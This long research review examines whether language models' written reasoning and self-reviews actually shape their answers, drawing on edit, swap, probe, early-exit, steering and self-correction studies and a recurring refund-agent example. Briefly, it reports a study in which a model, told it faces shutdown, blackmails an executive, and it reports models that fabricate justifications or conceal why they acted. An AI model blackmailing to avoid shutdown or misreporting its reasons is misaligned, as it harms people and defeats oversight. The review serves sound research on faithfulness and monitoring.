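Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. This type of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct final answers and proper formatting, so it does little to train a model to say when it has abandoned an earlier step.

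### Telling or training a model to follow the step

The models may have ignored edits because nobody had told them to expect any, so Somov and colleagues tried prompts that warned of possible edits and told the model to trust the step over the original input. The strongest version described the step as the ultimate truth, even where it contradicted common sense.

They also tried preference training (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred response followed the edited step, while the rejected one kept the answer that the original input implied. The table shows how much consistency remained after editing for the two models they trained.

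| Task | Qwen-3 8B: standard | Strongest instructions | Training | Llama-3.1 8B: standard | Strongest instructions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52% | 63% | 73% | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 21% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| Table checking | 19% | 19% | 26% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Code tracing | 30% | 30% | 37% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

Instructions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training did better overall, but the only large gain was Qwen's on chemistry grading. Llama's average gain of 12 points on code traces is uncertain because its results varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On fact-checking, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92%, but its response to edits stayed about the same, so a model can become much better at a task without relying more on the step.

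The conclusion that instructions have little effect rests mainly on these two small models. Larger models sometimes improved a lot. With the strongest instructions, the share of fact-checking cases that stayed consistent after editing rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. Qwen3-235B improved from 70% to 86% on chemistry grading, but still followed hardly any edits to code traces. Its fact-checking accuracy fell to zero under the strongest instructions. A model choosing between two verdicts should not be wrong every time, so the software probably could not read its answers.

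Training a model to obey an edited step makes sense when a teacher has corrected a rubric, but a refund agent trained to put its own review above the order record would repeat any mistake in the review.

### Questions without a right answer

Most of these tests use questions with a correct answer, which a model can return to after its reasoning is edited. Edits have much more influence when a question has no correct answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted an instruction to leave that item out at the start of the model's reasoning, worded as a thought, with either a plausible reason or an absurd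 one (hatred of humans).

The expected item then appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists with the absurd reason and 44% with the plausible one. For Qwen3-235B, which had followed few edits to code traces, it appeared in 8% and 7%. The two experiments also differ in that the model was now using its reasoning mode and the planted thought was close to a direct order. But they show that it is misleading to say a model follows or ignores its reasoning unless the task is also named.

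When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out, the models acknowledged the absurd planted reason in 1% to 18% of cases and the plausible one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise, they gave unrelated explanations. Asking an agent whether its review influenced its decision therefore cannot replace editing the review to see whether the decision changes.

### Giving an agent reasoning from another situation

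An agent may need its reasoning to keep track of a situation that changes as it works. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this with a small file system. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. Sometimes the software switched a file's lock and notified the agent of the switch but not the new setting, so the agent had to work out the setting from the history.

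The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When the models reasoned before every command, between 1.4% and 4.8% of their attempts to move or delete log files broke the rule about locks. Without reasoning, the rates were 22.8% and 15.2%. The researchers then took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows how many attempts targeted locked files.

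| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots of the same length as the reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from an unrelated episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Correct table of every file's lock | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots served as a placebo and gave no clear benefit, so the gain came from the content of the reasoning. More surprisingly, both models still moved locked files when they had a correct table listing those files as locked. They also attempted more moves than before, so the total number of violations did not fall. Correct facts alone were not enough, and the models' own reasoning seems to have helped partly by connecting the facts to a permitted command.

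For the swap experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Using their own reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B never moved the locked file. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. With the same reasoning, they moved the file in 45 and 41 pairs when it really was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing whether the file was locked altered the decision to move it in at most two pairs.

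This is strong evidence that the action depended on the reasoning, but a whole passage of reasoning contains a plan as well as facts. To separate the two, the researchers changed only the statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning. The move changed in just one pair, so the models seem to have followed the plan even when it no longer fitted the stated facts.

The result also varied between models. In a harder set of pairs, the lock had switched once since the history last gave its setting. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved files in this set, locked or unlocked, so the swap had little behaviour to change.

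An old step can do harm because the agent still reads it. The researchers found 75 situations for each model in which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then had the software lock the file. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with the notes still in its context and in 10 cases without them. A plan written at the start of a run could cause similar trouble if circumstances change. Such a plan would not be empty, because it would affect the result, but the agent might do better without it.

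These are small models from one developer, tested in an artificial environment. Their full history also stayed in context, so an agent that has lost its earlier observations might depend much more on its notes.

### How one sentence can change an action

Adding a sentence to an agent's reasoning can redirect it, but the effect depends on how close the agent is to a decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence asserting that its second most likely move was correct, and made it choose immediately. The table groups 201 cases by the probability that the model gave, before the interruption, to the move it would otherwise have made.

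| Probability of the eventual move | Share of cases that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption itself does not explain the effect. The correlation between confidence and resistance was much weaker once Okcu and colleagues controlled for how far the reasoning had progressed, so progress explains part of the trend. Even so, a tester who edits the refund agent's review only on clear-cut requests may underestimate its influence on difficult ones.

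They also transplanted longer passages, pairing a position on the grid with the beginning of the reasoning for a different position, where the model had made another move. On average, the model then gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move for its actual position 13% to 17%. As in the file-lock study, the model acted largely on the reasoning in its context. But it had to choose at once, so it had no chance to detect that the reasoning described the wrong position.

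The study's title refers to a measure of how well an action fits the information available to the model:

Belief–action gap = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here s is a possible state of the grid, a is the move the agent made, and a′ stands for each of the four moves it could have made. g is how much the agent values the place a move leads to, which the researchers infer from the agent's choices in many runs. E is the average over the states that seem likely given the model's internal activations. If the best move leads to squares worth 3 on average and the agent's move leads to squares worth 1, the gap is 2.

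Over 3,194 decisions, the gap was 0.47 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on information it already had. The estimate is rough, because the inferred values predicted the agent's move only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four moves. Three cases offer simpler and stronger evidence: the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway, much as the refund agent might note an earlier refund and still pay.

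### Sentences the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had little effect on a model's final decision. This seems to contradict the grid experiment, but their sentences were vaguer and the model could keep reasoning afterwards. In their main scenario, a model acting as an email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or another approach, to see whether these would deter the model from blackmail.

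Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. All of these changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. The researchers then resampled, as in their deletion tests, but kept only continuations whose next sentence expressed the meaning they wanted. These sentences had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail altogether.

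The difference seems to arise partly because a handwritten sentence does not fit its surroundings. In one run, the model was considering who held the passcode for the shutdown when the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The reasoning continued with the executive's keycard as though the sentence were not there. The model continued this way after 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones.

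The resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. A sentence such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, while many of the handwritten ones could appear anywhere. If that is the reason, a carefully handwritten sentence might do just as well. Immediate changes of plan were almost equally common, at 64.7% for handwritten sentences and 67.4% for resampled ones, so much of the difference must lie in whether the new direction lasted.

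Mathematics was an exception, with models carrying on unaffected after only 9.2% of handwritten insertions, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Handwritten edits are therefore sometimes strong enough, but before concluding that a step has no influence, a tester needs to check whether the model treats the edit as part of its own reasoning. The same problem could affect the edited rubrics and traces, since each contains an entry the model did not choose.

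Such tests are even harder to run on the most capable commercial models. Han and colleagues note that developers often prevent outsiders from editing these models' reasoning. When the researchers presented the flawed reasoning in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### Conclusions that do not follow from the reasoning

Even if an agent always does what its review recommends, the recommendation may not follow from the rest of the review. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for both kinds of break in simulated poker. The agents wrote down their chance of winning (their equity), the share of the pot they would have to contribute (the pot odds), a rule, and a decision. The rule was:

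- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05.
- Otherwise call.

The agents nearly always carried out the decision they had written. The action differed from the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. These low rates depended on having the agent label its decision. When software instead searched Haiku's free-text reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the measured mismatch was 26.4%, largely because Haiku often mentioned several options before settling on one. Reading the decision carelessly can thus make a step look empty when the agent followed it.

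The models' decisions also did not always follow from their numbers. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it had just written out, it should have raised because its equity was above 0.217, but it called on the grounds that the hand was only marginally strong. Haiku departed from its own rule in about 11% of decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in about 3%. Haiku chose the more cautious action in 99.5% of its departures, so random errors in comparing the numbers cannot explain them.

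A skilled player might sometimes agree with Haiku. The rule doesn't account for the opponents' likely hands or what may happen later in the round, and Wang describes it as a simple reference point, not an optimal strategy. As with the program that returns 8, an agent that departs from a written step may be using relevant information that the step leaves out. But an organisation with good reasons for a fixed rule will not want the agent to override it whenever a case feels marginal.

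Wang also told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications about the strength of the hand. This reduced such departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and almost all of the remaining ones were still cautious. Because Wang compared the parts of each response without editing any of them, the experiment cannot show whether Haiku worked from its numbers and then switched to a more cautious action, or was already likely to call before it wrote them down.

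## Experiments on when the decision is made

If the refund agent decides to pay before it writes its review, the review cannot have produced that decision. Timing experiments therefore test when in a run the outcome stops changing. Most study the reasoning a model writes before its first answer, rather than a review of an answer it has already given.

### Probes and early exit

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each word. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these numbers to predict something, in this case the answer the model will eventually give. The simplest kind calculates

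P(the agent will pay) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the text, and w is a list of weights that researchers fit on runs with known outcomes. The function σ converts the result to a probability. If a probe can predict payments from activations just before the review begins, the model already held information that predicts its decision.

Early exit, a form of the interruption test described earlier, cuts off the reasoning and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to make the model answer immediately. It doesn't use activations.

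*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses early exit on written arithmetic. Because an early answer may still change, the paper tests separately whether the model can give the right answer at a given point and whether its answer stays right at every later point.

### Predicting tool calls before reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose to use a tool before they start reasoning about it. Each model received a user's request and a list of tools, which sometimes contained nothing suitable. A probe applied just before the first word of reasoning could predict whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, was over 0.90 for both models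 on both sets of tasks.

The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered. The probe's first and last readings agreed in over 80% of cases, so the model's decision may have changed in some of the rest.

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, the researchers took the average activations in cases with a tool call and subtracted the average in cases without one. They then added this difference, v, to the model's activations h as it ran, a technique called steering:

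h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 cases.

| Model | Task set | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

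A push derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect was specific to this direction. The models' reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the induced calls, and they agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's 62 calls on When2Call. In 53 of those, its reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes.

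Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice of action before they deliberate. The steering results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers kept steering the model while it reasoned and answered, which could have changed the decision at any point. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned (62%) than when it answered directly (29%). If the decision was already final before the model reasoned, leaving the reasoning out should have made little difference. Steering may have affected the decision partly through the reasoning, or the longer text may have given the steering more chances to work.

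The probe may also have detected a fact about the request instead of a decision. Whether the list contains a suitable tool largely determines whether the model should call one, and the model's activations may encode this before it decides. A classifier given only the request and the tool list would be a useful comparison. In the file-lock experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi found that a simple classifier based on the words in the history identified the lock settings almost as accurately as probes on Qwen3-8B's activations (0.77 against 0.79).

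A model's answer is harder to predict in advance when the task needs reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes on five older models that were not specially trained to reason. Before the models wrote anything, the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social norms, but less well on logical deduction (AUROC 0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning generally helped most.

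### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe and early exit with a second language model that tried to infer the answer from the reasoning written so far. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires multistep reasoning about graduate-level science.

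On the recall questions, the probe and early exit often identified the final answer from the start, well before the second model could infer it from the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had been over 90% confident of the final answer since before the reasoning began.

On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how the accuracy of the probe and of the second model changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, still a sizeable gap on hard questions. If the pattern carries over to agents, a required review is most likely to be empty on routine requests, where it is also least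 needed.

*Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut the reasoning by 68% on recall questions and 33% on science questions. Accuracy fell by about 3% on the recall questions and not at all on the science questions.

Reasoning models often write "wait" or announce a sudden realisation, which looks like evidence of a real change of mind. DeepSeek-R1 produced 0.020 of these turning points per step in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 in the others. This difference supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

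Within a response, turning points did not reliably occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. They did in one Python question, where DeepSeek-R1 noticed that it had been applying Python 2 rules instead of Python 3 rules, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. The relationship varied between models and question sets, and it depended on how many steps apart the two could be and still count as near. A "wait" in the refund agent's review is therefore weak evidence that the agent reconsidered anything.

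The link with difficulty is also less settled than these results suggest. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer readable from activations with the answer in the text, for nine models on seven sets of questions. At 61.9% of steps, the two agreed on whether the model had reached the answer, and agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers treated the answer as reached in the text once the correct answer appeared there, even if the model was only listing it as an option.

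### The point at which an answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used early exit after every sentence to find where models settle on an answer in maths, logic and science problems. Let pᵢ be the probability a model gives to its preferred answer when software stops it after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

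commitment boundary = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests a sudden decision. The comparison is needed because some sentence will always have the largest increase, even if the decision is gradual. The largest increase came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problem set, and only 13–23% of the way through for Gemma 4 26B. After the boundary, confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning.

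Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve without reasoning, so the reasoning before the boundary did affect the answer. Models often assigned fairly high confidence to one or more other answers before reaching the final one. These runs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems and had it answer again. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it.

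| Numbers changed | Answers that stayed the same, changes before the boundary | Answers that stayed the same, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is uneven. The model had no later text that might have corrected changes made before the boundary, but it could still reach the answer from the intact earlier text when the changes came after it. Changing half the later numbers still altered 28% of answers, so the model did not simply ignore that text when reading it back.

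### Scoring individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combined early exit with an edit test to score each step of a model's reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model right after it, and measured the change in the probability of the model's final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

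Score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose a step repeats a calculation to check it. With the earlier steps intact, the final answer has a probability of 0.98 after the original check and 0.96 after the altered one. With the earlier steps changed, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Altering only the check would have shown a difference of 0.02 and made the check look almost useless, because the earlier calculation was enough by itself.

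Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or lower. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron 3 Super 120B's. In tests on Nemotron, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

These percentages may overstate how many steps are useless. Because the model has to answer right after the step, a step that sets up an equation may get a low score even if the rest of the solution depends on it. This could also be why later steps tended to score higher. The deletion test partly addresses this concern, since accuracy should have dropped if later work had depended on many of the low-scoring steps.

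Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. After the researchers corrupted earlier steps, models sometimes wrote a correct check, ignored it and gave a wrong answer. Steering the activations at the check corrected the answer in at most about 51% of these cases. The refund agent that notes an earlier refund and pays anyway may fail in a similar way, with a review that contains the right information but does not affect its decision.

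### An early leaning can still change

Cox and colleagues provide good evidence that an answer can be predictable before reasoning and still open to change. On the questions about anachronisms, their probes had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, and replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers. Substituting misleading reasoning, however, changed more than half of every model's answers. The file-lock and grid experiments, in which swapped reasoning redirected agents, also support this conclusion.

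A probe reading taken before the refund agent's review therefore cannot prove that the review is unable to change the decision. A tester could use the probe to find requests that the agent seems certain to pay, then run an edit test by inserting a review that identifies an earlier refund. If the agent still pays, that is much stronger evidence that the decision was already fixed.

### Agents that learn as they work

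Most of these experiments use exam or maths questions, where all the information is available at the start. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that longer agent tasks may have no single final answer and perhaps no comparable boundary.

Okcu and colleagues did use early exit on an agent, the one that moves around a grid to collect a key. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through, after changing six times on average. When the text contained an explicit choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 520 tokens (words or parts of words) before the choice appeared. The earlier reasoning therefore seems to have been needed to choose the move, but much of the later reasoning does not. However, each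 decision was only a single move, and the agent could see the whole grid.

An agent's situation can also change during a task, which makes early readings less reliable. In the file-lock experiment, Qwen3-8B could tell almost perfectly whether a file was locked if nothing had changed since the history last stated the lock's setting. If the lock had since switched an odd number of times, the model's answers without reasoning favoured the old setting and were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28. Reasoning before answering raised the AUROC to 0.77. A tester who read the model's belief before it reasoned would therefore often have recorded one that the reasoning later corrected.

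New information may itself settle a decision. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B answer each of 100 questions ten times, using a search tool. On questions where the agent's activations were similar across runs by the fourth step, the runs also tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). But the similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better (−0.63) and accounted for the link with activations. The agent may have settled early on those questions because its searches kept finding the same evidence.

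The refund agent has no information about an earlier refund until it opens the order record. If its review includes opening the record, a probe reading taken before the review is weak evidence about whether the review affects the decision. The timing evidence applies more directly to reviews in which the agent only rereads what is already in its context.

### Text written after the decision

Text written too late to affect the answer can still be useful as a record, like the log entries and risk labels in the refund example. Scalena and colleagues mention that such text could also support later turns in a conversation. If the refund agent decides early and then writes down the date of the previous refund, it can use that date in its message to the customer.

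## Before-and-after comparisons of self-review

Testers who record an answer before and after a review learn more from the comparison if they know the correct answer. Each case then has one of four outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Only two of these affect accuracy:

change in accuracy = share going from wrong to right − share going from right to wrong

Corrections and new errors can cancel out in this figure, which also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. A maths answer can change in this way, but the refund agent has only two options, so any change to a wrong decision corrects it.

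### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer, and answer again. After two rounds, all four models scored lower on every test they took. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since most models answered only 200 questions per test. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

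Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to software that checked the model's answers against the correct ones and stopped the revisions once they matched, as in the question-answering experiments with Reflexion. With this check, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so even random changes would have raised the score.

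Another reported gain came from a vague first prompt. The task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and the review then identified the missing ones. When the researchers added "ALL" to the first prompt, the model's coverage of the concepts fell from 81.8% on the first attempt to 75.1% after self-correction.

These models are old and did not reason at length before answering. Newer reasoning models often check their own work without being told to.

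### Reflection that mostly confirms the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this checking in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A separate language model marked every line of reasoning that stated a possible final answer. The researchers treated everything after the first such answer as reflection and compared each answer with the one before it.

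Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer and the last. Reflection used a reported 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, though the paper's detailed averages imply about 15% to 41%.

These percentages make reflection look emptier than it was. A model that corrects its answer once and then confirms it five times has a corrective share of one in six. In addition, most first answers were right, which left little to correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

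| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, the easiest set, reflection seems to have removed two-thirds of the errors. Some of these corrections may not be real, because people who checked the marked answers found about 6% of them faulty, and a misread first answer would look like an error that the model later fixed. But Kang and colleagues also ran what was in effect a removal test, using software to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it had stated an answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the errors. Across the five sets, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed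 to add. The results differ more on AIME 2024, where stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points but reflection had seemed to add only 0.4.

A refined version let the model continue on problems where a classifier predicted that reflection would help. It used 24.5% fewer tokens and scored 2.9 points lower. That may be a good trade-off for a maths tutor, but probably not for a shop that relies on the review to catch wrong payments.

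The researchers then trained two smaller models on sets of worked solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had the same number of tokens. Models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The trained models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem to gain those 0.3 points. When the training solutions came from a different model, later corrections accounted for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained.

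Training the models on more examples of successful correction did not help either. The chance that a wrong answer led to a right one stayed at around 4% to 6%, whether all or none of the training solutions contained a successful correction. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective solutions teach a model several ways to approach a problem, which improves its first attempt. If so, reflection can be useful in training data even if it has little effect on the answers a model gives in use.

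### Finding an error and acting on it

When a model checks its own work in one stream of text, it is hard to tell whether the model missed an error or detected it but didn't correct it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, used separate model calls to find errors and to fix them. An executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without access to the correct answer. After a rejection, the executor received the criticism and answered once more.

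Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions. One was the executor's own model, another was gpt-oss-20b from a different developer, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself.

| Outcome | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| Right to wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong to right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 39 | 36 | 48 |
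| Final score | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Llama-3.1-8B's review doubled token use and changed none of the 100 answers, although by the rule of three its true change rate could be as high as 3%. In one case it approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133. That review restated the executor's steps fluently and called them correct, so a reader who did not know the answer might have found it convincing.

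The same-model reviewer failed differently, as the 48 wrong answers show.

| What happened to the wrong answer | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted it | 7 | 21 | 46 |
| Reviewer rejected it, executor repeated it | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Reviewer rejected it, executor gave another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Reviewer rejected it, executor corrected it | 9 | 12 | 0 |

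The same-model reviewer rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers (85%), more than any other reviewer, but the executor corrected only 9 of them. The reviewer's catch rate was therefore 19%, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-20b, which rejected only 27. The same-model review's 6-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study is too small to establish which review was better.

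The same-model reviewer also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. The executor changed its answer in three of those cases, each time to a wrong one, and repeated the right answer in the other 15. Tanveer concludes that the executor ignored the reviewer, which made a poor reviewer look safe. If the executor had changed its answer all 18 times and been wrong each time, the final score would have been 43, below the 52 it got without a review.

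"Ignored" may be too strong a word, because the executor repeated its answer after 83% of the mistaken rejections but only 22% of the justified ones. It may have evaluated the criticism and correctly rejected it when it was mistaken. Or it may have solved the problem again without using the criticism, since it is more likely to get the same answer twice on problems it can solve. A test could send the executor a rejection with no explanation, or criticism written for a different problem, and check whether it repeats its answers at the same rates.

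The same test would show whether gpt-oss-20b's written criticism helped. Of the 28 answers it rejected, 27 were wrong, so a new attempt was unlikely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, much as in the older experiments that stopped at the right answer. The model might have made some of the 12 corrections even if it had tried again without any criticism.

The study was also limited to one executor, and Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution to stay within a provider's limits. Llama-3.1-8B had mostly returned empty text when given a longer prompt. Software could not read 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and treated them as acceptances, which may have hidden both mistaken and justified rejections. The reviewers came from different developers, so differences between them may not be due to capability, although the paper's title suggests they are.

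A larger experiment shows that an executor can also fail to act on good criticism. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two arrangements of the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 competition maths problems. In the first, a planner and an executor produced an answer and a reviewer sent advice back. In the second, three agents discussed a shared answer and could submit it only after all three approved.

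| | Reviewer pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repair after criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right, but its advice had less effect, partly because an agent in the discussion can revise the answer directly or refuse to approve it. When Yang and colleagues required the pipeline's executor to acknowledge each criticism, final accuracy fell. An executor can write an acknowledgement and keep its answer, so the requirement added another step that could leave the result unchanged. Putting the reviewer's guidance directly into the executor's working context helped somewhat.

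Acting on a review does not guarantee a better answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined cases where models changed an answer, either after debating with copies of themselves or after reviewing their own work. In the self-review tests, between 65% and 89% of the new answers were wrong. The harm is smaller than these figures suggest, because replacing one wrong answer with another only uses extra tokens, and the remaining changes may be real gains.

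It is unclear how much harm the changes did. Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer. For Llama-3.2-1B in debate, 6% of changes ended in a right answer. Together, these figures imply that its accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 42% to 33%. Answers that the software could not read may explain the discrepancy.

### Reviewing in a fresh session or with another model

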